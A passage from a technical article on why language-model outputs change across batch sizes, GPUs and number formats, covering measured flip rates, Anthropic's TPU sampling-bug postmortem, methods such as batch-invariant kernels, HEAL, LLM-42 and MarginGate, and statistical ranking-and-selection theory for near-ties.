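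In four of the models, the token from the reference run ranked among the top three in the batched run in every flip. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, however, the reference token ranked below 50th in about 10% of flips. Rounding is unlikely to explain such a large change in rank, so these flips would be the first to check for a software fault or a mistake in lining up the two texts.

### Changing the GPU type and count

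Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware as well. They ran four models on five sets of maths and programming problems in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, and these could use up to 32,768 tokens.

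One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was run in BF16 on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. Across the 12 configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, or about 2.7 problems. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of 9,190 tokens. These standard deviations are often quoted as a 9% variation in accuracy and a 9,000-token variation in length.

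Such a large variation in accuracy is about what we would expect if a coin toss decided each of the 30 problems, which would give a standard deviation of √(0.25/30), or 9.1 percentage points. A standard deviation from 12 runs is imprecise, so the true variation could be much smaller. On a set of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points, even though 99.6% of its texts differed somewhere. Much of the difference comes from the size of the test, because coin tosses on 500 problems would give 2.2 points.

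The length limit may explain part of the 9,190 tokens. Suppose 11 runs finish a problem in 8,000 tokens each and the twelfth gets stuck in a loop until it reaches the limit of 32,768. That one run produces a standard deviation of 7,150 tokens. A test of answer length should therefore report separately how many runs hit the limit.

The outputs of the two models without long reasoning varied much less in length on AIME, by 211 and 119 tokens. In FP32, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME did not vary, but some of its outputs on the 500 maths problems still differed (the paper gives both 2.2% and 5.8%).

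The 99.6% is not directly comparable with Du and colleagues' percentages, because Yuan and colleagues counted a problem if any of the 12 texts differed. If each of the other 11 configurations had an independent 30% chance of producing a different text from the first, 98% of problems would be counted.

Their tests of single factors also show less than they seem to. To compare GPU types, for example, they measured how much the probability of the leading token varied on each type as the GPU count and batch size changed. In BF16 on the 500 maths problems, the standard deviation was 0.0039 on the A100 and 0.0036 on the L40S, so the A100 was slightly more sensitive to those settings. To find out how many choices change when a request moves from an L40S to an A100, one would need to compare pairs of runs that differ only in GPU type.

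### From flips per token to changed texts

A flip rate of 0.48% and a divergence rate above 50% sound contradictory, but they describe different units. If every token has the same chance p of flipping, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.0048 and n = 256, the formula gives 1 − 0.9952²⁵⁶, or about 71%. The table applies it to roughly the range that Chu and colleagues measured.

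| Flip rate per token | 100 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 26% | 54% | 95% |
| 0.48% | 38% | 71% | 99% |
| 1.3% | 73% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The measured positions of first differences are also consistent with this. Chu and colleagues found a flip rate of 1.16% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition maths, which implies an average of about 86 tokens before the first difference. Yuan and colleagues tested the same model on the same benchmark and found that the first difference among their 12 texts came after an average of 65 tokens. We would expect the first difference to come sooner among 12 texts than between two.

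But the assumption that tokens flip independently at a constant rate fails badly when the length of the text changes. Du and colleagues tested whether longer texts diverge more often, using 50 harder maths problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens. TinyLlama's texts grew from about 170 tokens to about 600. Its 59% divergence on the short texts implies a flip rate of about 0.52% per token. At that rate, 96% of the longer texts should have diverged, but only 56% did. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same calculation predicts 95%, but 70% diverged. Fifty problems is a small sample, but sampling error can't explain gaps this large.

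One likely reason is that some texts contain more near-ties than others. Suppose half of all texts have a flip rate of 1% per token and the other half never flip. At 256 tokens, 46% of all texts have diverged. At 1,000 tokens, nearly all the texts that can flip have done so, and the total can't rise above 50%. An engineer who measured the pooled flip rate on the 256-token texts would get about 0.27%, because the texts that never flip contribute most of the positions. With that rate, the formula gives 49% at 256 tokens, which is close, and 93% at 1,000 tokens, which is far too high.

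The rate can also change within a text. For example, a small model that starts repeating itself may write hundreds of tokens with hardly any near-ties. Another experiment by Chu and colleagues may also show an uneven rate. When they corrected Llama-3.1-8B at every flip and let it continue, it needed an average of one correction per text. At a flip rate of 0.48%, a text that reached the 1,024-token limit would need about five. Either most texts were much shorter than the limit or later flips were rarer.

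The formula is therefore a reasonable way to check whether a flip rate and a divergence rate from texts of similar length are consistent. For longer texts, the engineer should measure divergence directly, or at least plot the share of texts that still agree at each position.

### Changed answers behind a stable average

In the test of Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Anyone who saw only those two numbers would conclude that the format made no difference. But Du and colleagues also compared the results problem by problem:

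| | Right in FP16 | Wrong in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in BF16 | 18 | 9 |
| Wrong in BF16 | 10 | 63 |

Nine of the 100 answers went from right to wrong and ten went from wrong to right, so the number of correct answers rose by only one. These 19 answers were about a quarter of the 82 whose text changed.

A change of format usually does less damage than this. The prompts in this test lacked the chat formatting the models were trained on, which kept accuracy low. When Du and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B its chat formatting, it scored 66% in both formats, and correctness changed on only 2% of problems. That was a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat formatting, but it suggests testing with the prompts the deployed system uses.

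Counting only changes in correctness can miss many changed answers. TinyLlama got only about 3% or 4% of the maths problems right in either format, so correctness could change on at most about eight of 100. Yet its final answer changed on 42%, nearly always from one wrong number to another. Such a change would still matter to an employee if the number determined their expense reimbursement.

Low exact agreement between texts can exaggerate how much their outcomes differ. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical texts in both formats for only 26.2% of 164 programming tasks. But when Du and colleagues ran the programs, the pass-or-fail outcome changed for only four tasks, which is 97.6% agreement. This agreement is meaningful because the model solved about half of the tasks, whereas a model that failed every task in both formats would show 100% agreement.

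Many changes to a program's wording, such as a different variable name or comment, don't affect what it does. Changes to maths answers are more likely to matter, and digits were eight times as common among the flipped tokens as among tokens overall. The share of texts that changed is therefore a poor guide to the harm, and each application needs its own measure. For the expense assistant, that might be the share of claims whose decision or amount paid changed.

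### How a token-selection fault reached Claude's users

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the usual tests missed wrong choices in a deployed system. The company serves its Claude models on several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs, and the fault was in the TPU code that selects the next token.

In December 2024, engineers found that this code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting that should always choose it. They added a workaround. The underlying cause was a mismatch in precision. The models computed token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32, and the compiler (the program that translates the model's code into chip instructions) could convert some operations to FP32 for speed. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable used differently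 rounded numbers.

As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has an FP32 probability of 0.4003, which BF16 rounds to about 0.4004. If one operation records the maximum as 0.4004, and the next keeps only tokens whose FP32 probability is at least that maximum, it removes the most likely token.

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers traced the cause and rewrote the sampling code to fix it. They deployed the new version on the 25th or 26th (the postmortem gives both dates) and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault. To find the most probable tokens quickly, the code used an approximate top-k function, which is supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

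Precision therefore caused the 2024 fault and prompted the rewrite, but the compiler bug caused the errors in 2025. Measuring margins would not have predicted the bug, because such a bug can discard a token no matter how far ahead it is. Margins can still help identify this kind of bug, because rounding is not a credible explanation when a choice changes despite a margin a hundred times the measured error.

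The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company rolled back the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution.

Before a release, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a trial with a small group of users. The postmortem gives several reasons why these did not reveal the problem:

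- Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token may leave the final answer, and the benchmark score, unchanged.
- The evaluations were noisy, and the company admits that it relied on them too heavily.
- Two other faults were degrading answers in the same weeks, with different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints pointed to no single cause.
- Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong.

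The bug was also hard to reproduce, because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

A token-level comparison would have been more likely than a benchmark to catch the bug. The faulty operation returned correct results on CPUs, so running it on both kinds of chip with the same scores, at every batch size in use, might have exposed the missing tokens. The test would have needed to run the production code unmodified, because adding debugging tools could make the bug disappear.

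Anthropic replaced the approximate function with an exact one and moved some other operations to FP32. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working code from broken code, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The correction may slightly change which tokens near the top-p cut-off are included, so the company advises that some users may benefit from adjusting that setting.

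### How many prompts a test needs

The right sample size depends on the measure. A test with 100 prompts gives only a rough estimate of exact agreement. Du and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 32% to 51% for TinyLlama's 41% agreement. With 300 prompts, the margin of error falls to about 5.5 percentage points either way.

Measuring flip rates takes many more positions because flips are rare. To measure a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 points, an engineer needs about 19,000 positions, even if they are independent. They usually aren't, since some texts contain far more near-ties than others. Resampling whole texts instead of single positions therefore gives a safer confidence interval. For the same reason, adding prompts helps more than making the texts longer.

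A test that finds no flips only puts an upper limit on the flip rate. When an event does not occur in n independent trials, the upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. Finding no flips in 10,000 positions is therefore compatible with a rate of 0.03%, which by the formula above gives a 26% chance of a flip in a 1,000-token answer.

Changes in average accuracy are the hardest to detect. In the Qwen2.5-3B test, 100 problems were enough to show that correctness changed on a substantial share of them (19%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 28%). But at that rate, reliably detecting a one-point shift in accuracy takes about 15,000 problems. Splitting a small test into subgroups makes changes even harder to detect. When Yuan and colleagues broke down their AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy was 3.33 points with two L40S GPUs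 and 13.47 points with four. Each figure comes from only three runs on 30 problems, and the researchers found no clear trend in such comparisons.

A common mistake is to count mismatches after the first difference, which greatly inflates the flip rate. If two 256-token texts first differ at token 34 and don't match at any later position, 87% of their positions differ, but only one flip has occurred in 34 comparisons.

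Once two sampled texts differ, the rest of each is in effect a new random draw, so their answers can differ as much as two answers from the same machine with different seeds. Yuan and colleagues generated 16 sampled answers to each AIME problem under each of six configurations. In BF16, average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.7 points across the configurations, depending on the model. They attribute most of this variation to limited precision, but with 480 answers per configuration, sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, so the figures don't separate the two causes. Running one configuration with several different seeds would show how much variation to expect without any numerical change.

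## Making the same input give the same choice

The right way to make choices repeatable depends on what varies between runs. A researcher who reruns prompts on one idle machine has an easier problem than a cloud service whose requests run on several kinds of GPU.

### What varies between runs

An engineer can go through the numerical configuration part by part:

- **Repeated runs.** With the same batch, software and GPU, ordinary kernels already give bit-identical results. If the system samples, it also needs a fixed seed.
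- **Batch sizes.** The engineer can either use kernels that ignore the batch size or let the batch affect the scores and then check the choices.
- **GPU types.** None of the methods below gives bit-identical scores on different GPUs. More precise arithmetic can make flips rare, though.
- **Number formats.** A BF16 copy and an FP16 copy of a model have slightly different weights. Full agreement is out of reach unless both load the same stored weights.

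Du and colleagues recommend keeping the entire configuration the same whenever someone needs an exact replay. This takes no extra computation, but the service can then use only one kind of hardware, and it can no longer guarantee an exact replay once that hardware breaks or the software is updated.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a language model needs such kernels for normalization, matrix multiplication and attention, because these operations add up many numbers. The other operations treat each number separately, so the batch normally does not affect them.

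An ordinary kernel splits a sum across more cores when the batch is small. A batch-invariant kernel could, for example, always split it into the same eight parts and combine them in the same order. The result then no longer depends on the batch, but the kernel will be slower at some batch sizes because eight parts will be a poor choice for them.

Because the scores are bit-identical, even exact ties break the same way every time, and nobody has to choose a threshold. The guarantee covers only one GPU type and one software version, because a different GPU or PyTorch version may return a different value, as Thinking Machines Lab notes.

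Two widely used serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch-invariant modes. Chu and colleagues tested SGLang's version of the lab's kernels on an NVIDIA A6000 and found that it more than doubled the running time. The slowdown depends on how well the kernels suit the GPU and the model, so it needs to be measured on the system being used.

### FP32 and LayerCast

FP32 keeps 16 more fraction bits than BF16, which makes each rounding error about 65,000 times smaller. Different orders of addition still give different sums, but far fewer margins are small enough for the difference to change the choice.

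Running everything in FP32 normally doubles the memory needed for the weights compared with 16-bit formats. LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, avoids this by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to FP32 one layer at a time. It still does all the arithmetic in FP32.

FP32 made the output much more consistent across Yuan and colleagues' 12 configurations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 500 maths problems, the average standard deviation of answer length fell from 2,774 tokens in BF16 to 139 in FP32. Accuracy on a set of easy programming tasks still varied by 0.37 percentage points, compared with 1.67 in BF16. One possible reason for the remaining variation is that vLLM's attention kernels use TF32.

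The main drawback is speed. Zhu and colleagues found that FP32 with LayerCast took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token as BF16, depending on the model and GPU. GPUs have special circuits for 16-bit multiplication, and on an H100 these are 14.8 times as fast as ordinary FP32 arithmetic. Chu and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown on the A6000, where LayerCast took 2.3 times as long as BF16 for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 4.5 to 4.7 times as long for four larger ones. Storing the key-value cache in FP32 also doubles its size, so the server can handle fewer or shorter requests at once.

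### HEAL

Zhu and colleagues designed HEAL to get most of the benefit of FP32 on 16-bit hardware by changing three parts of the calculation. The scores still differ slightly between GPUs, but rarely by enough to change the answer.

The vector that passes from layer to layer stays in FP32, which is cheap because the vector is small.

For matrix multiplication, HEAL splits each input into two FP16 numbers, a main part and a remainder. For example, the earlier decimal format with three significant digits cannot store 1,253.4, but it can store 1,250 and 3.40 separately. To multiply by 2, the computer doubles each part, then adds the results, 2,500 and 6.80, at higher precision to get 2,506.8. The fast 16-bit circuits do both multiplications, so keeping the extra digits takes a second multiplication instead of a switch to slow FP32 arithmetic.

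For attention, HEAL stores the keys and values in the cache as 16-bit integers, with a scale for each group of numbers. If the largest number in a group is 8, the steps between representable values are about 0.00024 across the whole range. FP16 has steps of 0.0039 between 4 and 8 because it uses much of its precision on numbers close to zero. The integers take no more memory than BF16, and HEAL splits them into pairs of FP16 numbers to multiply them.

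Zhu and colleagues tested HEAL on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using A100, H100 and MI300X GPUs. The table gives their results for Qwen3-14B. The extra time is calculated from their time per token.

| Method | Answers that differ from the FP32 reference | Extra time, A100 | Extra time, H100 | Extra time, MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.03% | | | |
| HEAL with only the FP32 vector and single FP16 multiplications | 1.36% | 11% | 14% | 8% |
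| The same, plus the attention changes | 0.92% | 20% | 29% | 41% |
| Full HEAL | 0.07% | 118% | 120% | 111% |
| FP32 with LayerCast | 0.01% | 1,131% | 1,211% | 339% |

Across five models, full HEAL added about 70% to 120% to the time per token and changed 0.06% to 0.10% of answers, or about three to five of the 4,500. The simplest version removes most of the changes with a small fraction of the added time, so it may be the better choice for a service that can tolerate a change in one answer out of 70.

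These percentages are based on final answers, which can match even when the texts leading to them differ. HEAL is therefore unsuitable for an auditor who needs to reproduce a text token by token.

### Checking every token

A server can generate text on its fast path and then check it, without making all the arithmetic repeatable. In LLM-42 (Gond et al., 2026), the server picks tokens with ordinary BF16 kernels, and a verifier recomputes each choice with kernels that always give the same result. If the two disagree, the server takes the verifier's token and continues from there.

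The final text is then the one the verifier would have produced. This guarantee depends on the verifier, which may produce a different text if it is later run on a different GPU type. Zhu and colleagues object that a repeatable verifier is hard to provide across mixed hardware.

Chu and colleagues measured how much LLM-42 increased running time on five models. On competition maths problems, the increase was 47.5% to 72.0% at a batch size of 8. At a batch size of 64, it was 106.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 122.7% for Qwen2.5-14B. The smallest increase was 32.5%, for Qwen2.5-14B on programming tasks.

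Most of this checking confirms tokens the server had already chosen. In the same five models, only 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens change when the batch changes, so it may be enough to check only the tokens at risk of changing.

### Recomputing only at small margins

Du and colleagues use the margin to decide when to recompute. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the logits in the usual format.
2. If the margin is at least 0.001, pick the leading token.
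3. Otherwise, convert the last internal vector and the output weights to FP32, recompute the logits, and pick the new leader.

They compared BF16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama, with both runs following this rule. The rule triggered a recomputation at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps and added less than 4% to the running time. On 100 maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, the share of problems where both runs produced identical text rose from 41% to 63%. On two sets of programming tasks, it rose from 36% to 61% and from 30% to 55%. In a repeat with 300 maths problems, the gain was 16.4 percentage points, so the earlier 22-point gain was probably a little high by chance.

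In BF16, a margin threshold of 0.001 mostly detects exact ties rather than small nonzero margins. When the leading logits are above 0.25, neighbouring BF16 numbers are more than 0.001 apart, so a margin below 0.001 has to be zero. This fits the share of steps that triggered a recomputation, which is close to the roughly 1% of steps that Felicio found to be exact ties. It also explains why moving the threshold between 0.0001 and 0.01 did not affect agreement.

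Recomputing tied scores in higher precision can break the tie. For the expense claim, BF16 stores both scores as 18.0, so list order decides. Recomputing in FP32 separates them again, and "approve" wins, as it does in FP16. Recomputing only the top two tokens was enough in TinyLlama, where it gave the same agreement as recomputing the whole vocabulary.

The 100 maths problems divide as follows:

| At the first difference between the two texts | Problems | Identical after the repair |
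|---|---|---|
| No difference to begin with | 41 | 41 |
| Margin below 0.001 | 30 | 22 |
| Margin of 0.001 or more | 29 | 0 |

The method failed in 29 cases because the margin was too large to trigger it. In another eight, it ran but did not make the texts identical. The FP32 calculation starts from the vector that the earlier layers produced, which differs between the BF16 and FP16 runs. If the difference is large enough, the two runs still pick different tokens. Even when the repair makes them pick the same token, the texts can diverge later.

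Agreement between the formats does not make the choices more accurate, either. At the steps where TinyLlama recomputed its scores, its new choice matched a full FP32 run 63% of the time. Since the contest is between two tokens, tossing a coin would match about half the time. For Qwen2.5-3B the figure was 51%, no better than chance. (FP16 alone matched the full FP32 texts more often than repaired BF16 did, so an engineer who is free to choose the format and wants accuracy would do better to use FP16.)

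### Why rounding the scores into bins did nothing

A simpler idea is to ignore small differences between scores. Du and colleagues divided each logit by 0.001 and rounded the result to a whole number, so that two machines with nearly equal scores should get the same whole numbers. They broke ties by choosing the token with the lower vocabulary number. Agreement stayed at exactly 41%, and results on the programming tasks did not change either.

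Du and colleagues explain that the scores in the two formats typically differ by about 0.026, or 26 bins. The two runs therefore still compare different numbers. A simpler reason the binning didn't help is that adjacent BF16 scores are usually much more than 0.001 apart, so different scores stay in different bins and equal scores stay equal. The binning left every ranking unchanged.

Wider bins would change some choices but would not remove the problem. Suppose the bins are 0.1 wide and "reject" scores 18.00 on two machines, while "approve" scores 18.049 on the first and 18.051 on the second. After division by 0.1 and rounding, "reject" becomes 180 on both machines, while "approve" becomes 180 on the first and 181 on the second. The scores are now tied on the first machine, which may reject the claim, while the second approves it. Without binning, both machines would approve the claim, because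 "approve" leads by about 0.05 on each. Binning moves the sensitive point from a margin of zero to the edge of a bin, where a difference of 0.002 can change the outcome.

### Why more FP32 lowered agreement

Recomputing more of the model in FP32 can produce lower agreement than recomputing the output layer alone. When Du and colleagues also ran the normalization step before the output layer in FP32, agreement fell from 63% to 44%.

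They argue that a wider repair changes scores at steps where the runs already agreed. At some of these steps, the choice then changes in only one run, and the texts differ from that point on. This can happen even if both runs become more accurate. Suppose "approve" leads "reject" by 0.01 in exact arithmetic, but errors shift the margin by −0.03 in one run and −0.02 in the other, so both runs reject the claim. A partial repair reduces the first error to −0.015 and the second to −0.005. The first run still rejects the claim, but the second now approves it.

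This explains how extra precision can lower agreement, but probably not why it fell so far. Recomputing the output layer at every step should create the same kind of new differences, yet agreement on the maths problems was 60%, only three points lower than with the threshold. Running the whole model in FP32 raised it to 88%. The 44% result is therefore a reason to test every partial repair, but only weak evidence against higher precision in general. Zhu and colleagues found that each time HEAL was extended to more of the calculation, fewer answers changed.

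### Where the output-layer repair stops working

In a separate test, the gain for TinyLlama fell as the batch size grew, from 17 points for single requests to 7 points for batches of two or four and zero for batches of eight. The size of the error does not explain this drop, because the last internal vector differed by about 1.3% between batch sizes of one and eight, and by a similar 1.1% or so between BF16 and FP16, where the repair works. Du and colleagues suggest that the new order of addition makes the batched run follow a separate computational path, but they do not test this explanation directly.

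Two experiments that ran only the output layer in FP8, in a version with just three fraction bits, show more clearly which flips the repair can fix. The vector entering that layer was identical within each pair of runs, so recomputing in FP32 gave identical scores. In the first experiment, the old threshold of 0.001 triggered this repair at only 3 of about 25,600 steps. With a threshold of 0.25, the repair ran at about 4% of steps, and agreement rose from 30% to 100%. In the second, which used Qwen2.5-3B, the same threshold raised agreement from 7% to 63%. The remaining failures must come from flips at margins above 0.25.

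When every linear layer of TinyLlama ran in FP8, agreement started at 10%, and the repair raised it by one percentage point. Raising the threshold did not help, because the vectors entering the output layer differed too much. An engineer can check in advance which case applies by comparing these vectors on a few prompts, though the batch-size result shows that this check can miss problems.

### MarginGate

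Chu and colleagues combine a margin threshold with an LLM-42-style verifier. When the margin is below the threshold, the verifier recomputes the whole step, including the earlier layers. If it picks a different token, the server uses that token and replaces the entry the step added to the key-value cache, which would otherwise describe a different token from the one in the text.

The server leaves older cache entries unchanged. Chu and colleagues found that the difference between the batched cache and a batch-invariant one stayed level until the first flip. It then jumped about 40-fold in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Small errors in the cache were therefore not building up from token to token. Correcting the cache only at the flips recovered the reference text in every run of the four models they checked.

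With a high enough threshold, MarginGate reproduced the reference text in every test run. How often it had to call the verifier varied a lot between models:

| Model | Threshold (nats) | Steps checked | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
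| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

For the DeepSeek model, checking half of the steps added more time than checking all of them. Each check in MarginGate takes two to four times as long as a check in LLM-42, so by these figures MarginGate stops saving time once it checks about 30% to 40% of steps. Part of the added time comes from the prototype, which has to go back and regenerate text after a correction because the serving software cannot overwrite a single cache entry. The saving is also smaller on other kinds of text. On chat conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, MarginGate added 39.4% to the running time and LLM-42 added 44.6%.

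The results for Llama-3.1-8B show the cost of catching the last few flips:

| Threshold (nats) | Steps checked | Texts identical to the reference | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 97.5% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 98.3% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 98.3% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 100% | 29.0% |

Going from 97.5% to 100% quadrupled the extra time. At the highest threshold, the server checks about 39 steps for every flip, because only 0.48% of this model's tokens flip. Most choices with small margins stay the same when the batch changes, but the margin alone is not enough to identify which ones.

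### Why a tested threshold is not a proof

Chu and colleagues chose each threshold as the smallest one that gave 100% agreement on a set of competition maths problems, and the 100% comes from the same runs they used to choose it. For other kinds of text, they reported the overhead but not the agreement. Their percentages are consistent with 120 runs per setting. Even if the runs were independent and the threshold had been fixed beforehand, no failures in 120 runs would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.5%.

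By the 2*e* rule, a threshold would be safe if it exceeded twice the largest possible change in any score. But nobody knows the largest possible change, only the largest one in a sample. For Llama-3.1-8B, Chu and colleagues measured a maximum of 0.91 among the leading tokens, which suggests a threshold of 1.81. Even with a threshold of 2, some texts still differed from the reference.

With a threshold of 8 nats, 2.5% of the DeepSeek model's texts still differed. Rounding should not overturn a margin that large, because the leading token is about 3,000 times as likely as the runner-up. If a software fault or a mistake in lining up the texts caused these flips, raising the threshold to 16 only hid the problem.

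The verifier may also make different choices for the same prompt. If it reads cache entries that the fast path wrote, those entries contain small errors that depend on the batch. The verifier's inputs could then differ slightly between batches, which could change its choice when the top options are nearly tied. Rebuilding the cache from the prompt would prevent this but take much longer.

A calibrated threshold is still useful, as long as the engineer remeasures its failure rate after every change of model, format, GPU or software.

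### Comparing the methods

The times below come from different GPUs and models, so they show only rough differences between methods.

| Method | What may vary | Guarantee | Extra time | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | Nothing | Bit-identical results | None | Hardware or software changes |
| Batch-invariant kernels | Batch size | Bit-identical results on one GPU type and software version | More than 100% in one test | New GPU type or software version |
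| FP32 with LayerCast | Batch size, GPU type | None, but flips are very rare | 133% to 1,210% | A few long texts still change |
| HEAL | GPU type | None, but about 0.1% of answers or fewer differ from FP32 | 70% to 120% | Texts can differ even when answers match |
| LLM-42 | Batch size | The verifier's text, if the verifier is repeatable | 32% to 123% | Verifier runs on another GPU type |
| MarginGate | Batch size | None beyond the tested runs | 9% to 85% at a batch size of 8 | Flips above the threshold |
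| FP32 output layer at small margins | Number format | None | Under 4% | Batches of eight or more, full FP8 |

### A worked choice for a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses Qwen3-14B to assign ICD-10 diagnosis codes to discharge notes. Zhu and colleagues mention such codes as a case where one wrong token can spoil the result. The service handles 10,000 notes a day in BF16 on a mix of A100 and H100 GPUs, often in batches larger than eight. When an insurer disputes a code, staff run the note again and need to get the same codes whichever GPU is free.

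Recomputing the output layer requires the least computation, but the batches are too large for this method, and the vectors entering that layer differ between the two GPUs. LLM-42 and MarginGate would need a verifier that gives the same result on both. LayerCast would work across both GPUs, but a 50-token answer on an H100 would take about 27 seconds instead of 2.

That leaves two reasonable designs. The hospital could use batch-invariant kernels and choose the GPU type from the note's text, for example by computing a number from the text and sending notes with even numbers to the A100s and notes with odd numbers to the H100s. The same note would then get bit-identical scores until one GPU type went out of service or the software changed.

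The other design is HEAL, which lets any GPU handle any note. A 50-token answer would take about 5 seconds on an H100 and 12 on an A100, and the hospital would need about twice as many GPUs for the same work. At the rate Zhu and colleagues measured, the answers for about 7 of the 10,000 notes would differ from the FP32 answers on each GPU type, so the two types could disagree on at most about 14 notes. In BF16, the answers for about 800 notes would differ from FP32 on each type. Their benchmark has one answer per question, but if a note needs five codes and each carries the same risk, the limit of 14 rises to about 70.

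This hospital should choose HEAL, because coding has to continue when one GPU type is down. Before relying on it, staff should run 3,000 archived notes on both GPU types, under light and heavy load, and compare the codes. If the codes all match, the number of notes per day whose codes change is probably below 10. The hospital can reduce the risk further by assigning each note a usual GPU type based on its text, so that notes switch types only during an outage.

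## Deciding what a system should do at a near-tie

Repeatable arithmetic makes a system resolve a near-tie the same way every time, but someone still has to decide which way that should be. The decision depends first on why the two scores are so close.

### Rounding error and uncertain estimates

The logits for "approve" and "reject" come from a fixed calculation, so the computed scores differ from the exact ones only because of rounding. Other scores are estimates. Suppose the expense assistant's judge rates two draft replies many times, with some random variation between ratings, and the assistant sends the draft with the higher average. Each average comes from a limited number of ratings, so it differs from the judge's long-run average by an amount that higher numerical precision cannot reduce.

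If two drafts have long-run average ratings of 7.01 and 6.99, BF16 rounds both to 7.0, because BF16 numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart. FP32 preserves the gap of 0.02. But if each average is estimated from 100 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its sampling error) is 0.5 × √(2/100), or about 0.07. The worse draft will then have the higher estimated average about 39% of the time, even with perfect arithmetic.

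With n independent ratings of each draft, the standard error is 0.5 × √(2/n). The gap equals 1.96 standard errors when

n = 2 × (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 4,802.

At about 4,800 ratings each, the better draft comes out ahead 97.5% of the time. A gap of 0.01 needs four times as many, about 19,200 each, because n depends on the square of the gap. (Even with 4,800 ratings, the measured gap will exceed 1.96 standard errors only about half the time, since it is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. Reaching that mark 90% of the time takes about 13,100.)

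An engineer can compare rounding error with sampling error by rerunning the ratings with the same seeds on another numerical configuration, then with new seeds on the original configuration. The first rerun shows the effect of rounding, and the second shows the effect of sampling. Higher numerical precision and additional ratings will not correct a judge that always favors longer drafts.

### Choosing the smallest difference that matters

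It is not worth collecting 38,400 ratings to separate two drafts that differ by 0.01 on a ten-point scale. Statisticians faced this problem in the 1950s when they compared crop yields and drug treatments, and their work grew into the field of ranking and selection. In *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, Bechhofer (1954) had the experimenter specify a difference in averages and the desired probability of a correct ranking at that difference. These two choices determine the number of observations needed.

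The specified difference, w, is the smallest one worth detecting. The indifference zone contains every case in which the best option leads the second-best by less than w. All other cases form what *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) calls the preference zone, and the procedure guarantees a correct selection only there. If the assistant's owner decides that 0.1 rating points is the smallest difference that matters, about 190 ratings per draft, instead of 4,800, are enough for 97.5% confidence.

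Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain why a guarantee needs such a zone. For a fixed number of samples, the probability of picking option A normally changes continuously with A's true lead over B. Without a zone, a 95% guarantee would require this probability to be at least 95% whenever A leads, however slightly, and at most 5% whenever B leads. A continuous function cannot jump from 5% to 95% at a lead of zero. With a zone, the probability can rise gradually as A's lead goes from −w to +w.

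The guarantee does not cover cases where the best option leads by less than w. Suppose three drafts have true averages of 7.00, 6.95 and 6.50, and w is 0.1. The best draft leads by only 0.05, which is in the indifference zone, so the guarantee does not rule out selecting the draft at 6.50. A guarantee of "good selection" does rule it out, because it requires the selected option to be within w of the best in every case. Hong and colleagues report counterexamples in which a procedure has the first guarantee but lacks the second, so an engineer should check which one a software package offers. *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* (Fabian, 1962) showed that Bechhofer's method of picking the largest average supports a stronger guarantee with no loss in the probability of a correct decision.

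An indifference zone also makes many flips harmless. Rounding an average near 7 to BF16 moves it by at most 0.016, so this rounding can only swap drafts whose averages are within about 0.03 of each other. An owner who has set w at 0.1 has already accepted either one. (An auditor who needs to reproduce the choice still has a problem.)

### Best-arm identification

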